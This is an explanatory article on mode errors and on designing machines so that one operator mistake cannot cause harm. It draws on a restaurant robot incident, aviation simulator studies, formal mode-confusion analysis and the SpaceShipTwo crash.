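# Designing AI so that a single operator mistake cannot trigger a dangerous mode

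## What is a mode error, and how does one command become dangerous?

Machines that have more functions than buttons usually have modes. A mode is a setting that determines what the machine does, or may do, in response to the same input. An autopilot can hold a rate of descent or an angle of descent, a humanoid robot can walk or dance, and a coding assistant can draw up a plan or carry one out. The operator, who gives the machine its commands, has to choose a mode that suits the situation and remember which one is active. Psychologists began to study errors in doing this around 1980, when computers were replacing dials and levers in offices and cockpits. The same errors now occur with humanoid robots and with software that acts for its user, where a single command can start a long run of actions before anyone steps in.

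### A dance beside a dinner table

Haidilao, a Chinese hot pot chain, keeps a humanoid robot at its restaurant in Cupertino, California, to entertain guests rather than serve food. Staff can use a remote control to make it dance, say hello, form a heart with its hands, give a high five or shake hands. Drawing on the Mercury News, Ngo reported in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control* (2026) that early in 2026 the robot switched to a more vigorous routine partway through a normal greeting and dance, and knocked plates and chopsticks off a table.

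One employee grabbed the robot from behind while trying to open the control app. Two more joined in, and all three repeatedly had to duck under its swinging arms. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes a video in which the robot keeps marching in place while they hold it, until the staff deactivate it and it freezes in the middle of a move. An NBC News technology analyst said that the robot had to have a kill switch, according to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026), but the staff apparently did not know about it or could not work it. The only damage was a few spilled sauces, but ThePrint's *A robot went rogue at a Chinese food restaurant in California* pointed out that one overturned bowl of broth might have caused severe burns.

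An employee and the company explained the event differently. The Daily Beast's *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos* reported that a staff member had hit the wrong button, and quoted an employee as saying that someone had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space". Haidilao told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control". The company said that the movements were preprogrammed, that a guest had asked to have the robot closer to the table than usual, and that the lack of space interfered with the performance. It also said the robot was in "celebration mode", according to Boran's *The robot didn’t go rogue*. Both accounts are short statements to journalists, and both could be true, since a guest may have wanted the robot nearer and someone may then have pressed the wrong button.

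Four different failures could produce such a scene:

- **Slip.** The operator presses a button other than the one intended. The employee's account, as the newspapers relayed it, describes a slip.
- **Mode confusion leading to a mode error.** The operator has a false belief about the mode the machine is in. Suppose that one button on a remote makes the robot wave in a greeting mode and kick in a dance mode. A waiter who thinks the robot is still in the greeting mode, and presses the button to get a wave, makes a mode error: an action that would be right in one mode, carried out while the machine is in another.
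- **Context mismatch.** The operator chooses the mode on purpose and knows what it does, but it does not suit the situation. A vigorous dance is fine on an open floor and wrong beside a table. The company's account describes a context mismatch.
- **Uncommanded change.** The machine leaves the commanded mode by itself, through a fault or through a switching rule that its designers built in. KTVU left open whether a software glitch had caused the dancing; Haidilao's statement denies a malfunction.

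The remedies differ too. Designers can improve the button labels and spacing, or the display that shows the current mode. They can also add a context check, which tests whether a commanded mode suits the present situation before that mode starts.

| Failure | Better label or more distinct button | Better display of the mode | Context check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Often prevents it | Helps only if it shows the selection before the machine moves | Stops it when the mode selected by accident does not suit the situation |
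| Mode confusion and mode error | Helps if each button has only one meaning | Often prevents it | Stops it only when the input would start an unsuitable mode |
| Context mismatch | No help | No help | Can prevent it |
| Uncommanded change | No help | Reveals it, perhaps too late | Helps only if the machine also checks changes that nobody commanded |

The employee's account belongs in the row for slips and the company's in the row for context mismatch, so they call for different repairs. If a waiter hit the wrong button, a guard over the "crazy dance" button might have been enough. If the staff started the usual performance on purpose, relabelling the remote would not have helped. A context check would be useful in either case because it compares the mode with the surroundings, regardless of what the operator meant. But KTVU describes the robot as moving too close to the diners during its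 dance, and a check made only at the start would have passed a robot that began clear of the table and drifted toward it half a minute later.

### Slips, mistakes and mode errors

In *Errors in Human Performance*, a 1980 report for the US Office of Naval Research, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman distinguished mistakes from slips. A mistake occurs before or as a person forms an intention, such as making the wrong choice, while a slip occurs in carrying out the intention, such as pressing the wrong button. Norman's later book *The Design of Everyday Things* gives an example of each. A man who adds milk to his coffee and then puts the cup in the refrigerator has made a slip. The people who computed an airliner's fuel in pounds instead of kilograms made a mistake, because they did what they had planned and the plan was wrong.

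In this scheme, a context mismatch is a mistake. Norman describes a kind of mistake in which a person follows a sound rule, such as "start the show when a guest asks for it", in conditions it wasn't made for. Slips are more common among skilled people than among novices, because skilled people give the task little attention. More practice with the remote control is therefore unlikely to stop someone from pressing the wrong button.

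Norman reserves the term "mode error" for devices whose controls do one thing in one state and something else in another. The University of Alberta lecture slides *Human Error* give an example from the text editor vi, where the "l" key moves the cursor right in one mode and types the letter l in the other. By this definition, pressing "crazy dance" was probably not a mode error. If the button always starts the same dance, its meaning doesn't depend on a mode. Norman's 1980 report usually classifies using the wrong control as a "description error", in which a person acts on something that resembles the target. The later book's remedy is to make controls look and feel different from each other, as cockpit designers do by shaping the landing-gear lever like a wheel.

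A true mode error is harder to catch because the operator's plan is sound and the operator performs the intended action. Norman's example is the fatal crash of an Airbus whose flight control equipment accepted either an angle of descent or a vertical speed. The pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet per minute, but they had accidentally selected the vertical-speed mode, in which −3.3 meant 3,300 feet per minute. The accident combined two of the failures in the table. A slip put the equipment into the wrong mode, and the pilots' false belief about the mode led them to enter a number that was dangerous in it. Airbus afterwards changed the display so that vertical speed always appears with four digits and the angle with two.

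Mode confusion can last a long time before it does any harm. When Norman's group watched people use an office copier, they found that users checked its settings mainly when they wanted something unusual. Otherwise users assumed the machine was in its default state, and often it was not. Norman concludes in the later book that mode error "is really design error", most likely where the equipment hides its mode and leaves the user to remember a choice made hours before. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the handbook *Behind Human Error*, divides the responsibility more evenly, since it holds that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that interprets the same input differently from mode to mode. The second view is more useful for most designers, who cannot get rid of modes because, for example, a machine with ten functions and two controls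 must have them.

### When the mode changes without a command

In all these examples, someone changes the mode, if only by accident. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots and their automated cockpits in the 1990s, extended the idea of mode error to automation that changes mode on its own. For example, an autopilot that is climbing to a set altitude switches to holding level when it gets there. The designers programmed this change years earlier, so it happens without anyone pressing anything at that moment, and the pilot has to notice it.

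Operators can no longer rely on remembering their last command. They must keep watching the machine for mode changes, which may come at any time. An operator who makes no slips and chooses every mode correctly can still be wrong about the current mode. The resulting error may also be an omission, such as failing to step in because the automation seems to be handling the situation.

A display helps here only if it shows the machine's actual mode. Norman's 1980 report describes how a relief valve indicator at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant showed the valve as closed during the 1979 accident when it was stuck open. The indicator monitored the control signal, not the valve. A robot's remote that lights up the last button pressed has the same flaw.

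### Modes in robots and software agents

In a humanoid robot, a mode usually selects the controller that moves the joints. Walking, standing and dancing are modes, and the same push on a joystick may move the robot forward in one and do nothing in another. A single routine such as "crazy dance" is also a mode, because it controls how the robot moves its arms and legs while the routine is running.

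In many newer robots, the controller is a learned policy, usually a neural network, that engineers trained rather than wrote by hand. Many times a second, the policy π takes the latest observation *o* and the commanded mode *m* and outputs an action *a* = π(*o*, *m*), such as a target position for every joint. Some robots have a separate policy for each mode, in which case *m* determines which network runs. The policy can respond to the robot's surroundings only through *o*. If *o* contains joint angles and balance sensor readings but no camera image, a nearby table cannot affect the action until the robot touches it. Haidilao called its robot's movements preprogrammed, which describes the choreography but doesn't establish whether a learned policy kept the robot upright while it performed.

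A software agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by running commands and editing files. Its most important modes control what it is permitted to do. If a user asks it to clear out old files, an agent in a planning mode lists them, while an agent in a mode that acts without asking deletes them. Agents also work under settings that nobody labels as modes. Course slides from Georgia Tech (2007) illustrate mode errors with a person who deletes a file while in the wrong directory. The current directory fits the definition of a mode because the same delete command removes different things depending on it. The choice between a test database and the live one also fits.

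### Why one command can be enough

Norman's 1980 report includes a method for finding where a machine leaves safety to the operator's memory. For each goal, the analyst lists what it requires, what enables it, what inhibits it and its side effects. Norman applied this to the copier, which ran whenever its ready light was on and someone pressed the start button, even if there was no original on the glass. The need for an original existed only in the user's head, and Norman remarks that errors occur where there are conditions of this kind. The same analysis fits the robot in Cupertino. On either account of the evening, the dance appears to have required only a command, and the need for enough room existed only in the heads of the staff.

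A copier that runs without an original wastes a sheet of paper. The dance was more serious because it put a good deal of force into the arms, continued without further input, and took three people and a phone to stop. A mode leaves time to correct a wrong command if it uses little force, acts in short steps, or can be stopped at once by anyone nearby.

Engineers have a stricter standard for machines that can kill, called single-error tolerance, which means that no single human error can cause a catastrophe by itself. To test for it, they check whether any wrong command the operator could give, in any state that normal operation can reach, would cause a catastrophe. A machine fails the test if even one would, however rare the error. The spaceplane SpaceShipTwo lacked single-error tolerance, and it broke up in 2014 after its copilot unlocked the tail too early.

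Human error rates show why operators' promises to be careful are not enough. Norman cites a finding that nuclear plant workers fail to reopen valves after a test as often as once in a hundred times. If every error made at that rate caused a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe in a hundred repetitions would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If a catastrophe required two independent errors, each at the same rate, the probability would fall to about 1 percent. But the errors may not be independent, since one tired or hurried person may well make both.

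Applying the standard also requires deciding what counts as an error. Boran argues in her column that customers will crowd, tease and film an entertainment robot wherever it works, so businesses should plan for a robot in the wrong place. If she is right, the robot standing too close to the table was a normal operating state rather than one of two errors, and a single press to start the dance was enough to expose the guests to its swinging arms.

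## Why do people command the wrong mode, and can designers foresee it?

Most of the evidence on mode confusion comes from aviation. Since the early 1990s, researchers have put working airline pilots into simulators and recorded what they noticed, where they looked and what they knew about their autopilots. Operators go wrong either by missing a mode that the machine displays or by seeing it and not knowing what it will do. Experiments with computer users have tested which signals help people remember a mode. Engineers have also developed ways to search a design for confusing states before anyone builds it.

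### Noticing the dive but not the mode

Johnson and Pritchett's *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (1995) recreated the mix-up between descent angle and vertical speed that Norman blames for the 1992 Airbus crash near Strasbourg. Twelve airline pilots flew landing approaches in a simulator at MIT. They believed they were testing a head-up display, a transparent screen that overlays flight data on the pilot's view outside. They had to command a descent angle of about three degrees, supervise the autopilot and take over by hand when the runway came into sight. They called out the settings they wanted, and an experimenter playing the co-pilot keyed them in. On the fourth approach, the experimenter secretly engaged the vertical-speed mode, so the aircraft descended at 3,200 feet per minute instead of at 3.2 degrees.

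One pilot saw the problem immediately and asked for the right mode. Another took manual control after losing about 1,500 feet. Six waited until they were about 500 feet above the ground to take over, which the researchers considered too low to avoid hitting it. Four did nothing before the simulated aircraft crashed.

According to the body of the report, all twelve pilots remarked on the descent rate during the flight, although the abstract describes the ten late pilots as unable to detect the high descent rate before they had strayed far from the glide path. Most also remarked on the rising speed, but eleven of the twelve failed to find the cause. Some asked for speed brakes or a slightly shallower angle, which made sense only if the autopilot was still holding an angle. One was worried by the descent but attributed it to the angle mode. Only two pilots noticed the labels that showed the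 mode, and both had already acted by then.

The conditions were harder than those in most cockpits. None of the pilots had flown that Airbus or used a head-up display, the simulator gave no spoken warning of approaching ground, and a real co-pilot might have caught the error. Because the experimenter selected the wrong mode, the study measured how well pilots detect a wrong mode rather than how often they select one. Even so, the pilots had three practice approaches and a light workload once the descent was established, and most looked for the explanation in the wrong place. When asked afterwards to suggest improvements, six wanted more distinct mode labels, three wanted separate selectors for the two modes, and two suggested an audible alert for "stupid" mode selections, which would be a simple context check.

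In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) also conclude, from years of simulator studies and incident reports, that crews seldom discover from the displays that they have misjudged the automation. They usually find out when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off. Woods and Sarter say such surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

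An operator who relies on the machine's behaviour to tell which mode it is in needs time to react between the first odd movement and the harm. There is usually enough time in an airliner at cruising altitude, but not when a robot's arms are near a diner's face.

### Looking at the label is not enough

Eye tracking shows how pilots miss the labels. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) outlines a study in which 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines flew a simulated one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The simulator recorded where they looked while air traffic control changed their route, altitude and speed.

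Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, give the results. After a mode changed, the display drew a green box around the new label for ten seconds. The researchers counted a change as missed if the pilot did not look at the label within 20 seconds:

| Kind of mode change | Share not looked at within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| The pilot selected the mode | 34% |
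| The mode changed by itself, as the pilot would expect | 31% |
| The mode changed by itself, less expectedly | 40% |

The first row shows that, in about a third of cases, pilots who had just selected a mode did not check that the aircraft had entered it. If they had pressed the wrong button, they would not have seen the error on the display. This is relevant to anyone who commands a machine by pressing a button.

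Looking at the label did not help much either. Three times in each flight, the researchers changed the display to show a mode that was wrong for that phase of flight and left it there for several minutes. The eye tracker recorded 31 cases in which a pilot looked at the false label, and the pilot called it out as an error in only one of them. Mumaw and colleagues leave open whether the pilots looked without taking the label in or did not know that the mode was wrong. A different event in the same flights points towards the second explanation. Before the descent, the autopilot was in a mode that would not start the descent automatically at the planned point. Four of the 20 pilots made sure that it was in the right mode beforehand. Nine of the others looked at the wrong mode's label while cruising and did nothing about it.

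Airlines often train pilots to call out every mode change, in the hope that saying it aloud will make them check it. Björklund and others tested this in a 2006 study of six Boeing 737 crews, which Mumaw and colleagues also review. In 12 simulated flights, the mode changed 521 times and the pilots made 146 callouts. The pilot had looked at the mode label before only 32 of them. In the other 114, the pilot announced the mode before looking, presumably from memory of the command or from expectation, so the callout reported what the pilot believed the mode to be instead of verifying it.

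### What operators don't know about their machines

Pilots who look at a mode label and fail to react may not know the mode well enough. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested this with 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and six were finishing their training on it. During a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the researchers set them tasks, introduced failures and asked what the automation would do next.

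Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The gaps in their knowledge were much larger for rare events. Just before takeoff, each pilot had to describe how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle sets engine power automatically, and below 64 knots it will push the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back. Sixteen pilots did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. One of the four who did mention it thought this was merely standard procedure and did not know what it prevented.

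Leaving a mode could be as hard as entering the right one. The pilots had to say how they would get out of the automatic approach mode if a controller suddenly ordered a new heading and altitude. Three pilots knew all three ways of doing so, and seven knew none. Six wrongly believed that pressing the approach button again would turn the mode off, as a second press does on many household devices. Later the researchers made the signal for the descent path fail, which removed an indicator from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display.

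Pilots in the trainer also made an error that a label on the button would not prevent. Seven of them entered a new target at least once and then forgot to engage the mode that would use it. Five of the seven were among the six pilots still in training, so practice reduced this error. Practice did less to close gaps in understanding, because normal flights seldom expose them. One pilot commented, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods argue that pilots learn a few methods that work and use them nearly all the time, so they get little feedback about the rest of the system. However, many of their results come from spoken answers, and a pilot who gives an incomplete answer in a trainer might still react correctly when the throttles start to move.

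A larger survey found the same unevenness. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, gave 202 airline pilots short accounts of an autopilot doing something unwelcome and asked why it had happened. They could use 178 of the questionnaires. The shares of pilots whose every explanation was acceptable were:

| What the autopilot did | Pilots giving only acceptable explanations |
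|---|---|
| Overshot the runway's guidance beam after a sharp turn | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot set a lower altitude | 49% |
| Ignored a turn command just after takeoff | 48% |
| Failed to join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 29% |
| Missed altitude limits in a programmed descent | 21% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 19% to 86%, but in its results 19 and 86 are numbers of pilots. Most pilots could explain the overshoot because a person flying by hand would overshoot for the same reason. The second case has no such parallel, because as the aircraft nears its target, the autopilot enters a mode that captures the old altitude and does not respond to a new one. In the last two cases, the flight computer works from stored data and calculations that the pilot cannot see. Pilots' flying hours, years of service and source of training did not predict the quality of their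 answers. Mauro and colleagues conclude that training should cover what each mode controls, what data it uses, what target it pursues, and what it does on reaching or missing that target.

Some wrong commands follow directly from gaps of this kind. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quoted a report from the captain of a Boeing 757 whose first officer had deliberately chosen a descent mode that would take the aircraft to 6,100 feet without accounting for altitude limits along the way. The aircraft was at about 9,400 feet shortly before a point it had to cross at 10,000 feet or higher. Nobody pressed the wrong button, and the display showed the mode correctly. This was a context mismatch, in the terms used for the restaurant robot.

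### A mode that the operator has to hold

A signal that pilots cannot ignore might help those who forget or never check the mode. In *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) tried such a signal in a simplified version of vi, a text editor whose letter keys either type text or move the cursor, depending on the mode.

Twelve expert users of vi and twelve novices took part in the first experiment. They moved through a text and typed "errorerror" after each of 75 capitalised words. That string made stray typing easy to recognise in the records. Every few seconds a second computer beeped and they had to click a numbered button with the mouse, which was meant to make them lose track. Everyone worked under four conditions. They switched modes either with keys or by holding down a foot pedal while they typed, and with each method the screen either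 turned dark pink during typing or stayed white.

Both the pedal and the pink screen reduced mode errors, and the pedal reduced them more. The method of switching accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in error counts, depending on how strictly the researchers defined an error, while the screen colour accounted for 4% to 5%. The pedal also helped people return to the text faster after an interruption, presumably because they spent less time working out which mode they were in. The pink screen had no measurable effect on how quickly they returned. For the experts, adding the colour to the pedal did not reduce errors further.

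The experts made somewhat more mode errors than the novices, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Many experts had also learned to press the escape key an extra time to make sure they were in command mode. This habit is harmless in vi, where a redundant press only causes a beep. On a machine where the same button switches a mode both on and off, the extra press would switch to the wrong mode.

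A pedal differs from a key in several ways, any of which might explain the result. For example, a pedal uses the foot, which leaves the hands free for typing. The second experiment, with 15 experts, therefore compared keys, the same held pedal, and a latching pedal that changed the mode with one press and changed it back with the next. If using the foot explained the result, the latching pedal should have done about as well as the held one, but the held pedal produced significantly fewer errors than either alternative. Under the stricter definition of an error, which leaves out the extra escape presses, the latching pedal was no better than the keys.

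Sellen and colleagues attribute the benefit to the effort of maintaining the mode. The person keeps their leg tensed for exactly as long as the mode lasts, so they don't have to check or remember which mode they are in. A coloured screen also lasts as long as the mode, but people can overlook it, and it competes with the text for their visual attention. Shift and Caps Lock show the same contrast, since Shift has to be held down while Caps Lock stays on by itself. Sound may also work. Sellen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Andrew Monk in which playing a sound with each mode-dependent keystroke cut mode errors by a third.

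The experiments involved two modes and seated people who worked for about an hour. A held control suits short, frequent modes better than a two-hour cruise or an overnight software task, and it can't distinguish among ten modes. It also prevents few errors other than forgetting the mode. A waiter who deliberately held down a "dance" button beside a table would know the mode, but the command would still be wrong. The waiter could easily stop it by releasing the button, so this use of a held control belongs with the designs for making wrong commands harmless.

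### How often do people pick the wrong control?

None of these experiments shows how often people select the wrong control in ordinary work. The best-known estimates come from nuclear power, in Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The handbook puts the chance of choosing the wrong control from a group of similar-looking ones at 3 in 1,000 if only the labels distinguish them, 1 in 1,000 if the panel groups them clearly by function, and 1 in 2,000 if they form part of a diagram of the plant. The first two figures have an uncertainty factor of three in either direction, and the last has a factor of ten. With that uncertainty included, the estimates range from about 1 in 20,000 to nearly 1 in 100.

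If the figures applied to a restaurant whose staff started 20 robot routines a day from a remote with labels only, they would start the wrong one about every 17 days, or about every 100 days with a panel like the plant diagram. A better layout is worth having, but even the lower error rate would be unacceptable if each error could injure a guest.

The handbook's error rates are less reliable than their precision suggests. Much of the handbook rests on expert judgement, because few plants had counted both the errors and the opportunities for them. It describes trained staff at fixed panels, and a waiter using a phone app in a noisy room may do much worse. The estimates also cover slips rather than mode confusion. A single rate per button press would be inadequate for mode confusion, because the rate would depend on how long ago the operator set the mode, what has happened since, and how visible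 the mode is.

### Finding confusion on paper

Designers can look for the places where confusion is possible without knowing how often it will happen. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives the standard example. Degani set his cruise control at 40 miles per hour in slow traffic on a rainy night. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for some ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten the cruise control was on. He lifted his foot to slow down on the ramp, which led to a curve and a busy intersection. Just below 40, the cruise control took over with a jolt and he lost control of the car, though no other cars were there.

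They divide the system into five levels, each combining a state of the machine with what the driver is doing:

1. The cruise control is off, and the driver controls the speed.
2. It is on but has no set speed, and the driver controls the speed.
3. It has a speed in memory, but the driver has braked and controls the speed again.
4. It is engaged at a set speed, and the driver overrides it with the gas pedal.
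5. It is engaged and holds the set speed by itself.

To search for confusion, an analyst draws one state diagram for the machine and another for the operator's belief about it. Here *s* is the machine's state, *b* is the state the operator believes it is in, and *e* is an event such as pressing a pedal or slowing to the set speed. The rule δ gives the machine's next state and the rule β gives the next belief, so each event moves the pair (*s*, *b*) to (δ(*s*, *e*), β(*b*, *e*)). Starting from a pair in which *s* and *b* match, a program applies every possible event and lists every pair it can reach. With five machine states and five believed states, there are at most 25 pairs. The analyst has to add forgetting as a change in *b* that leaves *s* unchanged.

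Degani's drive looks like this when the two diagrams run side by side:

| Event | Machine | Driver's belief | What the driver notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches the cruise control on | Level 2 | Level 2 | Nothing unusual |
| Presses "set speed" at 40 mph | Level 5 | Level 5 | The car holds 40, as expected |
| Presses the gas pedal to reach 60 mph | Level 4 | Level 4 | The car speeds up, as expected |
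| Drives ten miles and forgets | Level 4 | Level 2 | Nothing unusual |
| Lifts the foot on the exit ramp | Level 4 | Level 2 | The car slows, as expected |
| Speed falls to 40 mph | Level 5 | Level 2 | The car surges forward |

The driver's belief stops matching the machine's actual state in the fourth row, and nothing reveals the mismatch until the last row. Between those rows, the driver's experience is the same in levels 2 and 4. The change from level 4 to level 5 is also the only one in the system that happens without the driver doing something at that moment.

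Andre and Degani use a stricter test that avoids guessing what the driver has forgotten. They assume a driver who knows exactly how the cruise control works but remembers nothing of this trip, and ask whether the controls and displays are enough to predict what comes next. In this car they are not, because the switch is in the same position at levels 2 and 4 and no light shows that the system is engaged. After the driver's foot leaves the pedal, the car may keep slowing or the cruise control may take over at 40, and even a driver who had memorised the manual could not tell which. A light that came on only while the system was engaged would distinguish the two levels.

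Cars have since gained many more modes, because driver assistance may hold the lane, the distance to the car ahead, both or neither. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley kept a diary of six months driving a Tesla Model S and reported in *Autonomous Driving Systems* (2017) that she had experienced mode confusion and unexpected interactions between modes. She had these problems even though she is an expert on situation awareness and was watching for them, but one driver's diary can't establish how often they occur.

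### From surprise to a definition

The cruise-control test detects a display that hides the machine's state. In *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, Bredereke and Lankenau (2004) wanted to define mode confusion precisely enough for a computer to check for it in any machine that shares control with a person. They start from the principle that the machine must not surprise the user. It should never do what the user's mental model rules out, or fail to do what that model requires.

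Computer scientists already had a relation of this kind, called refinement, for testing whether a program meets its specification. Bredereke and Lankenau treat the user's mental model as the specification and the machine as the program. A trace is a sequence of events that can occur, and a failure is a trace together with a set of events that may be blocked after it. If *M* is the machine and *B* is the belief, the machine holds no surprises when

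traces(*M*) ⊆ traces(*B*) and failures(*M*) ⊆ failures(*B*).

The first condition excludes unexpected behaviour. The second excludes the absence of expected behaviour, such as a phone that gives neither a ringing nor a busy tone after the caller has dialled. The definition also allows for uncertainty. A user who knows only that the machine will react within a few seconds is not confused, whenever in that time it reacts. Existing software can check both conditions. The full definition accounts for what the user can perceive and which differences matter for safety.

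A small example in their paper shows why operators struggle to trace the cause of a surprise. The machine has four modes, but the user's mental model has only three. After the inputs *a*, *b*, *a*, *a*, the user expects the outputs *x*, *y*, *z*, *x*, but the machine produces *x*, *y*, *z*, *z*. The mismatch begins at the second input, when the machine enters the mode missing from the user's model, but the outputs don't differ from what the user expects until the fourth. A user who looks for the cause in the latest command is therefore looking two steps too late. Similarly, Degani's surprise came ten miles after the event that made it possible.

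Both methods need a fairly complete diagram of the machine. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis from MIT, starts from the harm instead. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and draws who or what controls what. The analyst then asks when it would be dangerous to give a command, fail to give it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons a controller might do any of these. For the restaurant robot, "start the dance" is dangerous when a guest is within reach of its arms. Possible reasons for giving the command anyway include that a waiter believes the button starts a gentle routine, or that a manager has told staff to bring the robot to the table whenever guests ask.

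Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, adapted this method to mode confusion in systems where human and automated controllers interact. Because STPA covers organisations and safety culture as well as people and software, an analyst can use it to trace confusion to causes outside the interface, such as the manager's instruction, which would not appear in a state diagram. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the general method to advanced AI systems, on the grounds that examining components one by one misses hazards that arise from their interaction. STPA's breadth rules out an exhaustive search. A program can list all 25 pairs in the cruise-control example, but no one can prove that a list of reasons for giving a dangerous command is complete.

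### Where these methods fail

The belief diagram is the weakest part of the formal approach, because someone has to guess it. Bredereke and Lankenau acknowledge that mental models are hard and expensive to extract from individuals. People learn and forget, and while working they use only the part of their knowledge that seems relevant. An analyst can take the belief from the training manual instead, but the pilots in the simulator studies had been trained and still held different beliefs. If the diagram is wrong, the search will report confusions that nobody has and miss common ones.

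They reply that an imperfect diagram can still expose problems that other people are likely to encounter. They quote the computer scientist John Rushby, who argues that most surprises in the literature come from automation so badly designed that no plausible mental model could represent it accurately. The cruise control example supports his claim, since the system fails even for a driver with perfect knowledge. The autothrottle case is less clear. The autothrottle follows a consistent rule that the pilots did not know, so the search would find the problem only if the analyst thought to leave that rule out of the belief diagram.

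According to Bredereke and Lankenau, Hourizi and Johnson object that surprises do not come from a wrong model alone, because people also tend to notice what confirms the mode they already believe in. The eye-tracking results support this objection. The Boeing 747 pilots looked at 31 false labels and called out only one, although a state diagram usually assumes that a visible label updates the operator's belief.

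Comparing the machine's state with the operator's belief cannot reveal a context mismatch. If a waiter deliberately makes the machine dance beside a table, the machine is dancing and the waiter believes it is dancing, so the two diagrams agree at every step. To find the danger, the analyst must add a third diagram for the surroundings, with states such as "clear floor" and "guest within reach", and mark the combinations that must never occur. The framework that Andre and Degani use has a place for the environment, but each added feature multiplies the number of combinations, and the analysis can include the table only if the designer has already thought of it.

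Learned policies also limit what designers can foresee. Engineers can usually diagram the software that switches a robot between walking, standing and dancing, because they wrote its rules by hand, and they can check the diagram for hidden or automatic mode changes. Within each mode, however, the policy responds to continuous readings, so there is no short list of states to diagram. Engineers can confirm that "dance" starts the dancing policy and that the remote shows the right label, but they cannot tell from the diagram alone where the robot's arms and feet will go on a slippery floor or after someone pushes it.

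## What have accidents shown about machines that one wrong command could destroy?

Designers use state diagrams and hazard analyses to look for dangerous commands in advance, while accident investigators start with a command that someone gave and ask what should have stopped it. The five cases here involve a spaceplane, an airliner, a drone, a missile battery and a radiotherapy machine. In each case, trained people gave ordinary commands in the course of their work, and all but the drone accident were fatal.

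### SpaceShipTwo: fourteen seconds too early

SpaceShipTwo was a rocket plane that Scaled Composites was developing for Virgin Galactic, which planned to fly paying passengers to the edge of space. To return safely, the plane tilted its twin tail booms upward by about 60 degrees, which slowed and steadied it. This mechanism was called the feather. The copilot needed two commands to raise the booms, first moving a pair of handles to unlock them and later moving another lever to raise them.

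The tail had to stay locked while the craft passed through the speed of sound. Between about Mach 0.8 and Mach 1.2, the air pushed the tail up harder than the feather's actuators could hold it down, according to the company's submission to investigators, published in SpaceRef's *Virgin Galactic Executive Summary* (2015). From Mach 1.4 the air helped hold the tail down, so an unlocked tail stayed down until the copilot used the second lever. Raising the tail therefore took two commands at Mach 1.4 but only the unlock command at Mach 0.9.

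The procedure called for unlocking the tail at Mach 1.4, during the climb, because a jammed lock would have forced the crew to re-enter the atmosphere with the tail down. If the copilot had not unlocked it by Mach 1.8, the crew had to abort the flight. An investigator suggested that he may have hurried to avoid an abort, according to the news report *Virgin galactic spaceship crash cause tail wings feathering*.

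On October 31, 2014, the copilot, Michael Alsbury, correctly called out Mach 0.8 about seven and a half seconds after the carrier aircraft released the craft. A second and a half later he announced "unlocking", and half a second after that he moved the handles, about 14 seconds too early. The tail rose without a second command, the craft pitched up at more than 9 g, and telemetry stopped within four seconds. Alsbury died, and the pilot, Peter Siebold, parachuted down with serious injuries.

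Alsbury announced the action, so he probably didn't reach for the wrong control. His error most resembles a context mismatch. Investigators could not establish why he unlocked the tail so early. He was recalling tasks from memory under time pressure, and SpaceNews reported that he had not felt the acceleration of a powered flight in this vehicle for 18 months.

In their safety analysis, Scaled's engineers correctly classed an uncommanded movement of the feather during the climb as catastrophic. They considered only equipment failures, and concluded that several independent systems would have to fail to cause such a movement. They assumed that pilots who had trained in the simulator and followed the procedures would operate the feather correctly every time, according to the synopsis by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in SpaceRef's *NTSB Executive Summary* (2015). SpaceNews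 reported that engineers and pilots at the company knew informally that early unlocking would be catastrophic, but nobody had put the scenario into the company's documents. Smithsonian magazine's *SpaceShipTwo Crash Was Due to Pilot Error* adds that the developers had worried mostly about a pilot unlocking too late.

Federal rules required an analysis of hazards from human error, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have caught the omission. The agency granted a permit in 2012 and renewed it in 2013 before noticing that the analysis fell short. It then issued a waiver that Scaled had not requested. FAA officials reasoned that Scaled's other precautions would prevent such errors from causing harm, but had not determined whether those precautions protected against a single human error.

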